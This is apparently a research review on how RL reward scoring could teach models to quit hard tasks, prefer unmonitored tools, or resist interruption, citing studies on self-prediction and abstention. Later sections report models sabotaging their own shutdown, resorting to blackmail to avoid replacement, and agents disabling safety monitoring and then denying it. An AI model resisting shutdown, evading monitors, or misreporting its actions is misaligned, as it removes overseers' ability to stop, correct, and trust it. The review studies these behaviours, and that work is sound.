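A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

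| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations calculate the standard deviation differently. With two successes, the other common formula gives +1.62 for each success and −0.54 for each failure.

If all eight attempts fail, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting every advantage to 0. Those attempts then don't teach the model to solve the problem or to avoid it. If a single attempt succeeds, it gets the largest advantage in the table, which teaches the model to repeat what worked rather than to give up.

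Groups with no successes are common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about two thirds of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no successes the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. The paper proposes giving the model the opening of a correct solution, so that some attempts succeed and the model has something to learn from.

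Training on hard problems can have effects other than avoidance. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a single hard problem strengthened internal features associated with filler and connecting phrases rather than calculation. The model's answers got longer, but it didn't learn to decline the problem.

### Where a model could learn avoidance

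A model can learn avoidance if it has an alternative within the task, such as quitting, taking a shortcut, asking for help or staying away from a monitored step. What it learns depends on how the designers score that alternative. Suppose four of eight attempts quit and four try, and one of those four succeeds. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantages are:

| Score for quitting | Group mean | Quitting | Trying |
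| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.325 | +0.075 | −0.075 |

If training rewards only correct answers, quitting can never score higher than trying, so the training should produce models that persist too long. If the designers give a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0.4 for admitting defeat, a model that succeeds 25% of the time will learn to quit.

A very small length penalty could have the same effect. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but two quit early and the other six lose 0.01 points each for their length. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so the two that quit get +1.73 each, the same as if they had been the only two to succeed. Without the division, they would get only +0.0075 each. None of the studies cited here tests whether models learn to quit in this way.

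Expected interruptions can influence the agent through the same comparison. Suppose a coding agent can choose between two tools, and a run scores 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails or is halted. The first tool solves the task 80% of the time if nobody steps in, but a monitor halts half of the runs that use it. The second has no monitor and works 60% of the time. The monitored tool averages 0.4 and the other 0.6, so the agent learns to prefer the one without a monitor. If the designers left halted runs out of the training data, the monitored tool would average 0.8, provided the halts were unrelated to how well each run was going.

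A2C, which learned to press the button that disables the off-switch in Leike and colleagues' test, also uses advantages from an on-policy critic. GRPO has no critic, but like evolution strategies, it scores each whole attempt by its total reward, so a halt lowers the score too.

### Can models predict their own failures?

To avoid a task because it expects to fail, an agent must have some internal prediction of failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do.

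The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts for similar tasks. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1, and the model could decline any contract. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. In general, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates and some aversion to risk, but those estimates were too high.

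This is the most direct evidence here that expected failure can lead a model to turn down tasks. But the researchers told the models the payoffs, showed them their record and asked for an estimate each time. A model could have worked out its decision from that information, so the experiment doesn't show that training had taught it to avoid hard tasks. A model that declines a contract doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded, like the agent that stops using the hard door. Nine contracts are too few to show whether a model would keep declining contracts for this reason.

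Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer work. They gave three models 100 programming tasks that usually required changes to several files, and had a separate copy of each model estimate the chance of success at different stages:

| Model | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after finishing | Actual success rate |
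| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates of success fell during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. They fell by similar amounts whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so a drop did little to predict failure. If Claude had handed its task to a person whenever the estimate dropped below 30%, it would have given up attempts that would have succeeded about as readily as those that would have failed.

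Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT, this request lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect work by about the same amount, so the estimates became more accurate on average but no more useful for identifying failures.

An overconfident model is less likely to avoid a hard task than one that estimates its own ability accurately. The comparison between V^π(s) and C(s) implies that it is also more likely to turn down useful help, and that its estimate of the loss from being stopped is higher.

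### Do agents give up on hard tasks?

Several studies from 2026 find that agents keep going when they should stop. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. This lets researchers control the difficulty without testing the model's knowledge. Models kept attempting puzzles they couldn't solve. When the prompt encouraged them to admit that they couldn't solve a puzzle, their refusals matched their abilities poorly.

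*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. No model handled both versions correctly in more than 60% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On 36% of the tasks that called for action, all 17 models succeeded, but they all succeeded on just 9% of those that called for holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

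Even an agent that recognises a lack of progress may not stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents looked up evidence and judged whether each result was useful. Without help, they rarely stopped to give an answer, even after judging five results useless. When the researchers stated a budget, the agents tended to stop near its limit instead of when the evidence ran out. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested did act on their estimates, but those models had explicit payoffs and had to accept or decline each time.

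Training would produce this persistence if quitting scored no better than failing. Models could also pick it up by imitation, since the worked examples they learn from usually end with an answer, or they could be following the instruction to complete the task. These studies don't separate the three explanations.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to give up on an attempt if doing so helps it reach the right answer. In *Re²* (2026), a model could abandon its current line of reasoning and start the problem again. It did this more often on harder questions, and it scored higher than a model trained with a standard method at every level of difficulty. If the current line has a 20% chance of success and a fresh start has a 50% chance, starting again has a positive advantage because the model would probably make mistakes if it carried on. Expected failure explains this behaviour well, but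 the model is still trying to answer the question when it starts again.

An older result looks more like avoidance. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three models from early 2025 wrote longer reasoning as puzzles got harder, but past a certain difficulty they wrote less, even though they were well below their length limit. They may have learned that long attempts at such puzzles fail. But GRPO gives no training signal on problems a model always fails, so the shorter reasoning could also be a side effect of what the models learned on easier problems.

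Imitation can also move a model away from hard steps without any estimate of success. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a student model that learns from a teacher's solutions. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 80% of the time and repeats an earlier step 20% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from seven others, it gives each of the eight a 10% probability, so repeating an earlier step becomes the most likely single action at 20%. A student that always picks the most likely action will keep repeating earlier steps, even though it has never received a reward or a penalty.

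### Do agents resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, began reporting in 2025 that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fuller version of Palisade's study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

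OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction in the prompt to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% with an instruction to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% with an instruction that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The models may have resisted shutdown because they had been trained to finish tasks and expected the interruption to leave the problems unfinished. But the researchers had also told the models to solve the problems, so they might just have been following the instruction that seemed more important.

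Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for the second explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test 1,000 times for each version of the instructions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
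| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs. The team counted any other action as a failure to comply, including attempts to save its answers or submit them early, so the other 93% were not all sabotage. In a third of these failures, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions also ended resistance by o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The results of Hudson's prompt experiment were similarly sensitive to wording.

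However, the last row of the table fits both explanations. Once the task is finished, shutdown causes no loss, so V^π(s) − C(s) is zero and an agent trying only to avoid such a loss would also comply. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority may also change what it expects to count as success. Some commentators suggest that reasoning models act as if a hidden grader will score them at the end, as happens in training. If so, they would comply once they expected the grader to reward compliance.

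In the discussion of the DeepMind post, critics objected that the behaviour is still worrying even if it comes from the task. They argued that a model that avoids shutdown so it can finish a task is reasoning in the way safety researchers have long feared, and that a clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One commenter replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is easier to control than one a model carries from task to task.

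One commenter quoted a test by Anthropic that removed the conflict between goals by giving the models no explicit goal and letting them find out that their replacement would have the same aims. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the description of the new model. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion about the test. The models may also have been imitating their training text, which includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

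Thorstad adds that the Palisade study used a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that occurred despite a direct instruction came from one of the thirteen models.

Real incidents are even harder to interpret. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied doing so.

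None of the studies cited here separates the effect of expected interruption from the effects of imitation or instruction-following, because they compare prompts and finished models rather than models trained with and without interruptions. The maths problems in the DeepMind test were also very easy, so the models had little reason to expect failure, and the results don't show whether a model would accept shutdown more readily during a task it expected to fail.
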